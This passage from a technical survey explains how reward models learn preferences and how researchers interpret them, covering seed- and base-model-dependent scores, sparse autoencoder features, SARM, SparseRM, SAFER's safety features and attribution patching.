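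The 32 features capture much of what a reward model learns from subjective comparisons. Movva and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a pair won by the first response above a pair won by the second. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, their features averaged 0.672, and a fine-tuned reward model averaged 0.766, so the features account for about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. This share varies widely between datasets. The features reached 0.700 against the reward model's 0.716 on LMArena, but only 0.587 against 0.789 on HH-RLHF, so the HH-RLHF labels evidently depend on much that the features leave out.

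A property's absence from the list of features is weak evidence that it never varied, so the list cannot replace a full search of the pairs. When Movva and colleagues increased the dictionary for Community Alignment from 32 features to 128, the number of distinct, well-described features rose from 24 to 72. They chose the smaller size because its features were less repetitive.

The regression shows only correlations, but Movva and colleagues also tested whether the labels behind a feature determine a reward model's scores. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on LMArena and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. It chose the safe response in 8.9% of cases, so it was systematically scoring harmful answers above refusals. They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again.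 Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no detectable change on the rest of the benchmark. The comparisons had fixed this preference, and it carried over to new prompts.

The sustainability result shows how comparisons can reveal a preference without showing when it applies. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so a general dislike of environmental concern is unlikely to explain the result. Movva and colleagues conclude from the examples that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could learn to penalise irrelevant remarks or to penalise sustainability, since both rules fit pairs in which the topic is always irrelevant. The two rules would score a response about sustainability differently only when someone asks about it.

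### Training runs that diverge

If the comparisons leave preferences open, reward models trained on the same pairs should give different scores to unfamiliar responses. The main evidence comes from *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), who pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five versions differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

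Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models were about equally accurate on pairs held out from the training data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers then had pairs of reward models pick the best of 64 summaries from a policy. Two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary 43% of the time, while two with different pretraining did so 26% of the time. Random picks would agree 1.6% of the time.

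Part of this disagreement may be harmless, since a set of 64 summaries can contain several nearly equal ones. The rewards are a better measure of its size. The average summary scored 0.67, while the summary that a model picked scored 2.88 under that model, 2.63 under models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 under models with different pretraining. So about three quarters of the apparent gain over the average summary remains when the pretraining seed changes.

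Models with equal accuracy on familiar pairs may not agree there either, because two models that are each right 71% of the time could be wrong on different pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues have stronger evidence from reinforcement learning. They measured how similarly two reward models ranked a policy's summaries, and found that the rankings became less similar as training went on, most of all under a weak KL penalty. Throughout training, the rankings were also less similar for models with different pretraining seeds than for models that shared one. This fits the argument about the whole network, since changing the pretrained weights changes which responses' scores rise and fall together.

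### Preferences inherited from the base model

Switching to another company's base model, trained on different text, is a much bigger change than switching the pretraining seed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten public reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

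To test whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues used 54 variants of the question and a published list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (success, skills) and communion (love, friends). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. The same split appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to the words, even before instruction tuning, so the split predates the preference data.

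They then trained their own reward models from the two base models with identical data and settings. On 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to close most of it. Ordinary preference pairs evidently contain some information about these words, directly or through shared weights.

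However, 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen, a third base model, still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after that much training. Two public reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. That term may also preserve the base model's biases. One-word answers are also very different from what a policy normally writes. Christian and colleagues cite earlier searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens, which found similar patterns, but they call this evidence preliminary.

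Malik and colleagues found that the choice of base model affects how reward models score full-length responses. They trained 120 reward models while varying the base, the data and the training settings, and compared the best run for each combination. After training on two preference datasets together, the model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct chose the correct maths answer out of four 71.6% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 69.9%. Instruction tuning the base also affects the resulting reward model. Reward models built on the plain Llama 3.1 8B averaged at best 64.9% across the benchmark, against 72.8% for those built on its instruction-tuned version.

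Malik and colleagues conclude that the base model overwhelmingly affects performance in some domains. Their figures suggest that this depends on the preference pairs used for training. When trained only on the Tulu pairs, the Qwen and smaller Llama models scored 64.5% and 63.9% on maths, a difference of about one question among 183. The choice of pairs also had large effects in other domains. With the smaller Llama base, training on Skywork pairs rather than Tulu pairs raised the score for recognising off-topic answers from 76.2% to 92.3% but lowered the score for factual accuracy from 75.4% to 62.5%.

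### Whether a score that depends on the seed is a preference

If a hundred training runs on the same pairs gave verse scores scattered evenly around zero, it would be odd to say that the training method produces a preference about verse. Each run's score would depend on the chance values of its starting weights, and its sign would not indicate what annotators want. On this view, researchers should use "preference" only for the part of a score that is stable across runs and treat the rest as noise.

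A policy trains against a single reward model, which scores verse the same way every time. If that model's weight on verse is +0.4, the policy has an incentive to write poems, even if another random seed would have produced a weight of −0.4. Predicting the model's scores therefore requires accounting for its seed-dependent preferences as well as those the comparisons fix. Neither the annotators' judgments nor the training data can explain the seed-dependent preferences.

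Someone who predicts from the training pairs alone will be right about verse in half of the runs, while someone who can read the weight of +0.4 or −0.4 in the network will be right in all of them. Interpreting the network therefore improves most on studying the data when scores depend on the seed, but a description of one network's features may be useless for a retrained version of it.

Retraining can help locate the source of a preference. If the margin changes sign with the fine-tuning seed, the preference probably came from the initial head weights or the order of the training pairs. If the margin keeps its sign across seeds but changes with the base model, pretraining is the more likely source. Christian and colleagues found a consistent difference between model families. In all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma language models of different sizes, "Freedom" ranked higher relative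 to "Love" in the Llama model. However, they kept the seed fixed when they trained their own reward models, so those runs do not show how much a new seed alone would have changed the rankings.

Developers can also average the scores of several runs, which together are called an ensemble. In the verse example, +2.0 and −2.0 average to zero. A more cautious rule subtracts the standard deviation from the average and gives −2.0, which discourages the policy from writing verse while the runs disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues tried both rules, along with the median and the minimum. The median and minimum make sense only if every model uses the same arbitrary constant for a given prompt, so they added a small penalty during training that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

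Summaries chosen by best-of-64 selection with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy's on 85.3% of prompts, as judged by a larger reward model. Averaging five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90.0%. Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, and later work has tried to reduce that compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes one design in which several heads share a single network. Averaging can cancel out differences between the heads, but all of them inherit any preferences the shared network acquired in pretraining.

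Agreement between runs does not prove that the comparisons fixed a preference. In the HH-RLHF helpfulness data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, lists made up about 8% of the preferred responses and about 8% of the rejected ones, so when only one response in a pair was a list, annotators chose it roughly half the time. Yet reinforcement learning raised the share of lists in the policy's responses to about 50% for three of the five reward models with different pretraining, and for their average. Perhaps lists tend to accompany something annotators did prefer. Movva and colleagues found that HH-RLHF annotators favour direct advice over clarifying questions, and a policy that gives more advice may well give it in lists.

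## Splitting a reward model's activations into features

In a real reward model, the head's weights apply to the entries of the last activation vector, not to features. So researchers have to rewrite that vector in terms of features, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), before they can read a weight like the +0.4 in the verse example.

### The encoder, the TopK rule and the decoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from that list. In the TopK version, which Zhang and colleagues use, the equations are

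f = TopK(W_enc (h − b_dec))

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The matrix W_enc has one row for each feature. Multiplying a row by the vector gives a number that is high when the vector matches that row. TopK keeps the k highest numbers and sets the others to zero. If k is 2 and the numbers for four features are 3.1, 0.2, 2.4 and −0.5, the strengths are 3.1, 0, 2.4 and 0. Column i of W_dec is d_i, the direction of feature i, so the rebuilt vector ĥ here is 3.1 d₁ + 2.4 d₃ plus the constant vector b_dec. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b_dec to reduce the loss ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one.

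Without the TopK rule, the SAE could rebuild a 4,096-entry vector from its 65,536 directions in infinitely many ways, most of them using thousands of features at once. The rule limits the SAE to a few directions per vector, which favours directions for properties that recur across many texts. But the loss measures only the distance between the rebuilt vector and the original, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

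Many SAEs use a penalty instead of the TopK rule. They set negative strengths to zero and add λ times the sum of the strengths to the loss, where the constant λ controls how many features are active. The penalty also lowers the strengths of features that belong in the description. In a reward model, this shrinks those features' contributions to the score, which are proportional to their strengths. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a Gated SAE, a variant that determines whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is.

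The scale of a strength is also a convention. Doubling the direction d_i and halving the strength f_i leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged, so researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1. They can compare strengths, or the weights that multiply them, across features only after doing this.

### Where to attach the SAE and what to train it on

Zhang and colleagues attached their SAE halfway up the network, citing evidence that early layers mostly combine tokens into words and late layers prepare the prediction of the next token. They compared layers in a 28-layer, 3-billion-parameter Llama model, dropping every layer above the SAE. The resulting reward model scored 36.2% on RewardBench 2 with the SAE at layer 7, 53.6% at layer 10, 62.5% at layer 14, 64.2% at layer 21 and 62.9% at layer 28. These scores measure how good a reward model the remaining layers can make (only a quarter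 of them remain at layer 7), not how clear each layer's features are. In *SAFER*, a study of safety features in reward models, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) attached their SAE three quarters of the way up.

Every token has its own activation vector, so researchers also choose which tokens to use. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on all tokens learns many features about individual words. Zhang and colleagues wanted features of whole passages, so they trained only on the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, where the vector tends to summarise what came before. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2 with this SAE and 71.5% with one trained on all tokens. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* averages each feature's strength over all tokens of the response. The average describes the response reasonably well, but the reward head uses only the last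 token, so multiplying the average strengths by the head's weights does not give the reward.

Dictionary size and k had little effect on benchmark scores. In the 3-billion-parameter model, dictionaries 8 to 32 times the length of the activation vector gave scores of 62.5% to 63.9%, and k values of 48 to 240 gave scores of 62.0% to 62.9%. These choices matter more for interpretation, because a small dictionary may merge two properties into one feature and a large one may spread one property over several. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that features can duplicate or absorb one another. With absorption, a feature for lists might be inactive on numbered lists because a more specific feature represents them. Someone who knew only the general feature's weight would then mispredict the scores of numbered lists, even though the label "lists"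 fits every passage on which the feature is active.

An SAE is unlikely to learn a direction for a property that rarely appears in its training text. Zhang and colleagues trained their SAE on 50 million sequences, about a billion tokens, from OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages. Shi and colleagues trained first on 100 million tokens from the same collection and then on safety-related preference data, because general text contains too little of the material they wanted to study. SAE training needs neither preference labels nor rewards, so researchers who want to predict the scores of poems can include poems in the training text.

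Researchers can fit the SAE to the reward model itself or to the base language model it started from. Shi and colleagues fit theirs to the reward model, so their features describe the activations that produce the score. This approach requires a new SAE for every reward model. In *reward-lens*, a software library for interpreting reward models, Nadaf (2026) estimates that fitting one takes 8 to 24 hours per layer on one A100 GPU. Public SAEs exist for several base models, and *SteerRM* (2026) describes applying such SAEs to existing reward models. Using the same SAE for two reward models that share a base also makes them easier to compare. However, preference training changes the activations, and the base model's SAE may miss a direction that became important only during that training.

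*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) follows Movva and colleagues in fitting the SAE to the difference between paired responses. The resulting features can help explain the reward margin between them but cannot break down the reward of a single response.

### From feature strengths to a reward

Suppose the SAE is fitted to h, the vector that the reward head multiplies. Let e = h − ĥ be the reconstruction error. Then h is exactly the sum of the active features, the constant vector and the error:

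h = Σ f_i d_i + b_dec + e

The reward is w_r · h + b. Multiplying each part of h by w_r gives

r = Σ f_i (w_r · d_i) + w_r · b_dec + b + w_r · e

The feature's alignment with the reward, w_r · d_i, is how much the reward rises when the feature's strength rises by 1 and nothing else changes. Anyone with the reward head and the decoder can compute it for every feature without running the network on any text. The next two terms, w_r · b_dec and b, are the same for all responses. The last term is the head applied to the reconstruction error, which varies between responses. Nadaf's version leaves this term out and uses an approximation sign instead.

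In a margin, the constant terms cancel:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = Σ (f_i(y₁) − f_i(y₂)) (w_r · d_i) + w_r · (e(y₁) − e(y₂))

For example, a response might activate two features, with strengths 4 and 2 and alignments +0.5 and −0.8. If the constant terms add up to zero and there is no reconstruction error, the first feature adds 2.0, the second subtracts 1.6, and the reward is 0.4. In a new response, the strengths are 4 and 0, so the features predict a reward of 2.0. But the new response also has a property that the SAE has no direction for, and applying the reward head to the resulting error gives −1.5, so the actual reward is 0.5. The features correctly predict that the new response scores higher, but by 1.6 instead of 0.1. If the error term had been −1.7, they would have ranked the two responses in the wrong order.

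A low reconstruction loss doesn't rule this out, because SAE training treats errors in all directions alike, while the reward depends only on the error's component along w_r. If an activation vector has length 100 and the error has length 20, the SAE leaves only 4% of the squared length unexplained. But if w_r has length 0.1, the error term can be anywhere from −2.0 to +2.0. It is zero when the error is perpendicular to w_r and ±2.0 when the two are parallel. Researchers should therefore report the error term in units of reward and check it again on unfamiliar text, where it may be larger.

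The formula also depends on whether the SAE is fitted before or after the network's last normalisation. Llama-type models divide the final vector by its overall size and multiply each entry by a learned constant before the head uses it. The constants can be folded into w_r, but the size differs between responses. If the SAE is fitted to the vector before this step, the whole weighted sum has to be divided by the vector's size. For example, a response with a sum of 12 and a size of 4 scores 3.0, while one with a sum of 15 and a size of 6 scores 2.5. The terms that were constant also no longer cancel in a margin, because they are divided by a different number for each response. Fitting the SAE to the normalised vector avoids both problems.

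For a feature in an earlier layer, w_r · d_i captures only its direct effect on the reward. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, so some of the feature reaches the head unchanged, but the feature also changes what later layers add to that vector. Researchers have to estimate these indirect effects by attribution and check the estimates by ablation.

Nadaf had not yet applied the feature formula to a real reward model, but listed two questions for that experiment: whether a few features have much larger alignments than the rest, and whether a few features account for most of the variation in reward on new data. If both are true, a person could predict scores from a short list of features.

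### A reward model with the encoder built in

Zhang and colleagues avoid the error term by changing the reward model itself. Their design, SARM (Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model), which appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, cuts a Llama model off at half depth, places an SAE encoder there and puts the reward head directly on the feature strengths. The reward is

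r = Σ f_i w_i

with one learned weight w_i per feature. The decoder is needed only to train the SAE, and SARM has no later layers. This makes the weighted sum exact for every response, familiar or not, because anything the encoder leaves out can't affect the score.

Zhang and colleagues first fit the SAE to the language model's activations on web text. They then freeze the encoder and train the head and the layers below the encoder for three passes through Skywork's set of about 80,000 preference pairs. The finished version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, called SARM-4B, has 4.3 billion parameters. Its SAE has 65,536 features, of which 192 (about 0.3%) are active on a given vector.

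The table gives seven of the features Zhang and colleagues describe, with labels by GPT-4o.

| Label | Weight, in ten-thousandths | A passage on which the feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 | says that an approach makes code reusable |
| General advice | +7.63 | the same sentence about reusable code |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 | offers to answer further questions |
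| Guidance and support | +3.60 | offers to help with something else |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 | advises living frugally and using aliases |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | describes services that steal card details |
| Risk-taking and consequences | −8.85 | lists the penalties for identity theft, then calls it worth the risk |

Each of the seven weights has the sign its label suggests, although Zhang and colleagues chose these features as illustrations. At equal activation, "calculations and programming" adds 2.2 times as much to the reward as "guidance and support". A weight does not show how much a feature matters overall, because a feature with a large weight may activate weakly or rarely.

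Making the reward a sum of features did not lower its accuracy. On RewardBench 2, SARM-4B scored higher than any other model in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, including GPT-4.1 (72.3%) and a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model (72.2%), but the comparison did not include the benchmark's leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The next table compares SARM-4B with two altered versions and the older Skywork model, a full-depth Llama model that Skywork trained on the same preference collection.

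| Model | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 73.6 | 68.5 | 42.5 | 63.9 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 79.6 |
| SAE trained on all tokens | 71.5 | 68.0 | 40.6 | 62.3 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Encoder with random starting weights | 68.4 | 65.7 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 88.9 | 88.2 | 64.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 | 69.7 | 40.6 | 60.1 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 71.7 |

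SARM-4B's lead over the Skywork model comes mostly from the ties part, which tests whether equally good answers get similar scores. Without that part, SARM-4B averages 72.4% and the Skywork model 71.7%. The drop to 68.4% with a random encoder shows that SAE training helps the reward model, but not that the features match their labels. Neither table row isolates the encoder's effect, because that would require a comparison with a half-depth model that has an ordinary reward head.

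### Changing one weight

Because the reward is a weighted sum, a preference is easy to change by adjusting a feature's weight. If a feature has strength 2.0 and weight 0.3, tripling the weight raises the reward by 1.2, while responses on which the feature is inactive keep the same score. To try this with safety, Zhang and colleagues used the safety part of RM-Bench to find the feature whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected responses. They then multiplied its head weight by a constant and scored the responses in RewardBench 2 before and after the change.

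They divided those responses into the preferred responses to safety prompts and everything else, including the rejected responses to the same prompts. The distribution of rewards moved clearly upwards in the first group and hardly changed in the second.

The rewards were certain to change wherever the feature was active, so the informative result is where it was active. A feature chosen on one benchmark was active mainly on the safe responses of another, which is a modest success in predicting scores on new prompts. However, the second group mixes the rejected safety responses with the responses to all other prompts, so a change confined to the rejected ones would be hard to see. Zhang and colleagues also show only the distributions, not how many pairs changed winner. A feature that is active on refusals in general would produce the same pattern while also raising the reward for refusing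 harmless requests. Researchers would have to score refusals of harmless requests separately to check for this.

### Whether features keep their meaning during training

After fitting the SAE, SARM freezes its encoder and trains the layers below it on the preference pairs, so the encoder's rows stay the same while the vectors they multiply change.

Training can raise the score of a chosen response by increasing the weights of the features active on it, or by altering the lower layers so that features with positive weights become more active on it. The second method changes what the features respond to. For example, if a feature with a positive weight was originally active only on worked calculations, the lower layers could learn to activate it on well-organised prose too, because annotators preferred such prose. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't penalise this because it has no reconstruction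 term.

The change may be small, because three passes through the data in batches of 512 pairs amount to fewer than 500 updates, and the learning rate is low. Zhang and colleagues also label the features after this training, so the labels describe the finished model. But after this training, the SAE's original training is weaker evidence that each feature has a single meaning, and labels from the base model may no longer apply. Researchers could measure the change by running the same passages through the original and retrained layers and correlating each feature's activation strengths between the two. They could also put the decoder back and check whether the reconstruction error has grown.

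In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by leaving the language model unchanged. They take a public SAE for a middle layer and record how often each feature is active on chosen and on rejected responses. They keep the 128 features most associated with chosen responses and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. For each response, they take the dot product of the activation vector with each of these 256 features' directions and feed the results to a small network with one hidden layer, which outputs the score. They train only this network, using about 1,000 preference pairs on a single topic such as safety or truthfulness.

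SparseRM makes the features stable, but the score is no longer an exact weighted sum of them. The small network is nonlinear, so the effect of one direction on the score depends on the other 255. The products also don't measure how strongly each feature is present. An activation vector has some component along almost every direction, so nearly all 256 products are nonzero on every response, and overlapping directions pick up each other's content.

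High accuracy is also poor evidence that the selected features are the ones that matter, because a score can be accurate even when its inputs have no particular meaning. With Gemma 2 9B as the language model, accuracy on a safety dataset was 94.4% using the selected directions, 92.4% using the actual SAE strengths, and 93.0% using randomly chosen directions. On a truthfulness dataset, the figures were 93.6%, 91.4% and 90.7%.

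Liu and colleagues also argue that SAE directions cope better with unfamiliar responses than the full activation vector does. A reward head on the full vector was slightly more accurate than SparseRM on held-out pairs (94.7% against 94.4% for safety). But when they used each reward model to filter a policy's responses and trained the policy on those that remained, SparseRM gave the better policy on all three datasets, by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 points. The safety datasets have about 1,000 test pairs, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

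### Labels from a limited set of passages

GPT-4o labelled SARM's features from passages that all came from RM-Bench. It also rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature's passages fitted a pattern. Features that were rarely or never active on RM-Bench got no label.

RM-Bench covers chat, code, maths and safety, but GPT-4o wrote almost all of its text. A label that fits this text may therefore not fit a poem or another model's writing. Some labels fit even the published examples loosely. The same sentence about reusable code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice", and one of the three passages for "ethical considerations" is an offer to answer further questions, which is unrelated to ethics. If that feature partly tracks polite endings, adding one to any answer would raise its reward, which nobody would predict from the label.

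People and language models often agree when they rate features from selected passages. Shi and colleagues asked human annotators and GPT-4o to rate how relevant 500 features were to safety, on a five-point scale. Over 80% of the features received identical ratings, and the ratings never differed by more than two points. But both saw the same passages, so an unrepresentative selection would mislead them in the same way.

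Researchers have labelled preference-related features automatically since early work with SAEs. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) studied language models fine-tuned on feedback, rather than reward models, to see whether they could recover the feedback from the models' activations. They trained two SAEs with different dictionary sizes on each of the five layers that fine-tuning had changed most, and labelled only the features that appeared in both. They used GPT-4 to describe these features and classify each as relevant or irrelevant to the fine-tuning task.

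In one task, the models learned to write positive film reviews, with a reward based on published sentiment scores for words. When Marks and colleagues set the features that GPT-4 had labelled relevant to zero, the average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in a third. So some of the labelled features affected the output, but most of the learned behaviour remained without them. Marks and colleagues caution that an SAE can combine several properties in one feature or learn features that the network does not use.

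Bills and colleagues developed a more demanding test of labels for single neurons. GPT-4 writes a description of a neuron from some passages, then uses only that description to predict how active the neuron will be on each token of a text. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Researchers could apply the same test to a reward model's features on an unseen response type before computing any rewards. This would help to locate the cause of a wrong prediction. SARM's weights are known and it has no error term, so if a reward predicted from all active features is wrong, the predicted feature strengths must be wrong. In an ordinary reward model, reconstruction error could make the predicted reward wrong even if all the predicted strengths were right.

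## Ranking features by their effect on the score and checking the ranking

Researchers rank features by importance and study the top of the list, because 65,536 features are too many to go through to predict a score, even with a reliable label for each. The four common measures of importance can produce very different rankings for the same network. Only some of them estimate how the reward would change if a feature changed.

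### Activity and alignment

One measure compares how active a feature is on chosen and on rejected responses. In SAFER, Shi and colleagues give feature i the contrast score

s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C)

where h_i⁺ is the feature's total strength over all chosen responses in a dataset, h_i⁻ is its total over the rejected ones, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across features. The constant keeps rare features from reaching the top because of a few activations. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 200/500, or 0.40. A feature with totals of 3 and 1 has the same ratio but scores only 2/104, or 0.02.

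The contrast score needs one pass through the network per response, however many features there are. But its formula doesn't include the reward, so replacing the reward head with random weights would leave every contrast score unchanged. A high score shows that a feature correlates with the annotators' choices, and the correlation may come from something else that differs between the two groups. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward pieces of reasoning with 1,000 low-reward ones. The high-reward texts are also longer, so a feature that tracks length could rank high. Shi and colleagues' totals have a similar weakness, because they add up strengths over a whole response and so give longer responses more weight.

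The second measure is the feature's alignment with the reward head, w_r · d_i, which takes one dot product per feature. If the SAE sits immediately before the head, the alignment times a difference in the feature's strength is also a causal effect, because removing that difference would change the margin by exactly that amount. This also holds for SARM, where Zhang and colleagues changed a preference by editing one weight. For a feature in an earlier layer, the alignment covers only the direct effect, so it can give the wrong size or even the wrong sign of the total effect.

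### Ablation and gradients

Ablation measures a causal effect in any layer. Researchers subtract f_i d_i from the activation vector, run the remaining layers and record the change in reward:

Δr_i = r(f_i = 0) − r

Activation patching sets f_i to its strength in another response instead of to zero. Both methods need a separate run for each feature. With 192 active features per vector and 1,000 responses, zeroing takes 192,000 runs for a single token position. Inactive features need no runs because zeroing them changes nothing.

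Gradients give an estimate of these effects for much less computation. The gradient ∂r/∂f_i is the rate at which the reward changes when the strength of feature i changes slightly, including any change that passes through later layers. Attribution patching multiplies this rate by the whole change in strength, from f_i to a new value f_i′:

Δr_i ≈ (f_i′ − f_i) · ∂r/∂f_i

*SAGE* (2024) reports that the estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the entire network. The estimate treats the reward as a linear function of the feature's strength, so it can be badly wrong. If the reward has levelled off at the current strength, the gradient is zero even when removing the feature would lower the reward a lot. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over S points between the old and new activations, which takes about S backward passes.

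Attribution patching and integrated gradients estimate a causal effect without carrying out the intervention, so their accuracy has to be tested. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an early test on language models, comparing attribution patching with real patching for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. *AtP* (2024) explains why attribution patching misses some components. In some cases, a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and cancel. In others, attention weights are so close to their limits that small changes barely move them.

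In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error of attribution patching in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They mostly tested attention heads, which carry information between tokens. For the five components with the largest real effects in Llama 3.1 8B, attribution patching was off by 20% to 53% of the range of effects, depending on the task. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

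They also propose a way to spot such cases without patching. They compare the first-order estimate with the next term in the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. For the misranked head, this term was 1.32 times the estimate, well above their warning level of 0.3. In one model, that level flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong.

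The effects of single SAE features were far easier to estimate. For about 2,500 features in each of two GPT-2 layers, the gradient estimates correlated with the patching results at 0.9999 and 0.9996. Changing one feature usually moves the activation vector only a little, so a linear approximation works well. GPT-2 is small and isn't a reward model, and Zhang and Wang tested these features on only one task. Still, their result suggests that researchers can rank single SAE features with gradients first, then ablate only the highest-ranked ones.

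### Safety features in SAFER

SAFER is the fullest use of a contrast ranking on a reward model. Shi and colleagues trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets. They ranked the 16,384 features of their SAE by the absolute value of the contrast score. GPT-4o then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and they kept 32 features rated 5. Ratings clustered near 5 for the 100 highest-ranked features but were spread out for 100 random ones, so the contrast score does favour safety-relevant features.

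Shi and colleagues used this list to look for bad training pairs. For each response, they added the strengths of the features with positive contrast scores, subtracted those of the features with negative ones, and divided the result by the number of tokens. A pair's score is the chosen response's value minus the rejected response's value. A low score means the annotators preferred the response that looks less safe by these features. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% or 10% of pairs and trained new reward models on the rest. As baselines, they removed pairs at random or selected them by the original reward model's margin. The table shows RewardBench accuracy averaged over the five fractions.

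| Reward model and test | All pairs kept | Random removal | Removal by margin | Removal by features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, safety | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.5% |
| 1 billion, chat | 89.4% | 90.3% | 89.3% | 90.2% |
| 3 billion, safety | 94.9% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| 3 billion, chat | 89.1% | 90.4% | 90.8% | 91.1% |

Using features to choose which pairs to remove gave the best safety accuracy at every fraction removed and for both model sizes. On chat, it was no better than random removal for the smaller model and slightly better on average for the larger one. Removing 4% of the pairs produced the biggest safety gains, raising accuracy by 1.9 points to 94.2% for the smaller model and by 1.6 points to 96.5% for the larger one. On the 740-pair safety test, these gains amount to 14 and 12 more correct answers. The advantage also depends on the number of features used. In the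 smaller model, a list of 16 features gave an average of 92.5% and a list of 64 gave 92.9%, both closer to the 92.3% without removal. Having GPT-4o-mini score the pairs directly gave no improvement (92.2%), so the features seem to capture something that direct scoring misses. In the opposite test, reversing the labels on the highest-scoring pairs reduced safety accuracy much more than chat accuracy.

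These results are evidence that the features can be used to find training pairs that matter for safety. They are weaker evidence about what determines the reward, because the new reward models were trained on the changed data without the feature list.

### A feature whose sign and label disagree

Feature 1472 ranked first of the 16,384, with a contrast score of +0.59, which means its total strength was at least 3.9 times as high on chosen responses as on rejected ones. But GPT-4o described it as active on content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Together, the positive score and this description would mean that annotators in a safety dataset preferred harmful content.

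More likely, the feature is active when a response discusses such material, even to object to it. The rating could not have revealed the problem, because GPT-4o was instructed to give a 5 to both unsafe content and refusals. Feature 11702 has the reverse mismatch. Shi and colleagues list it among the negative features, although GPT-4o and a human annotator both describe it as promoting respect and avoiding harm. In one of its example pairs, the rejected response refuses to explain a backstab move in the video game *Dark Souls*. The feature may therefore track caution in general, which annotators disliked when it was unnecessary.

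These mismatches can lead to opposite predictions. We would expect feature 1472 to lower the reward of a new response with hateful content if we went by its label, but to raise it if we went by its contrast score. Neither measures the feature's effect on the reward, but ablating the feature on such a response would show which prediction is right for this reward model.

Shi and colleagues report an intervention of this kind for a different feature, 3389, which GPT-4o associates with refusing harmful activities. They multiplied its strength by 5 while the reward model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. The rewards of the chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs. In one safety pair, the chosen response's reward rose from 4.72 to 5.94, and the rejected one's did not change. So the feature raises the reward. The chat result mostly shows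 that the feature is inactive on ordinary chat, where multiplying its strength has no effect. If the effect is linear, the feature at its normal strength adds about a quarter of a point to a chosen safety response. The effect may not be linear, though, because a fivefold strength may be far outside the range that the later layers normally receive.

### Zeroing the formatting features

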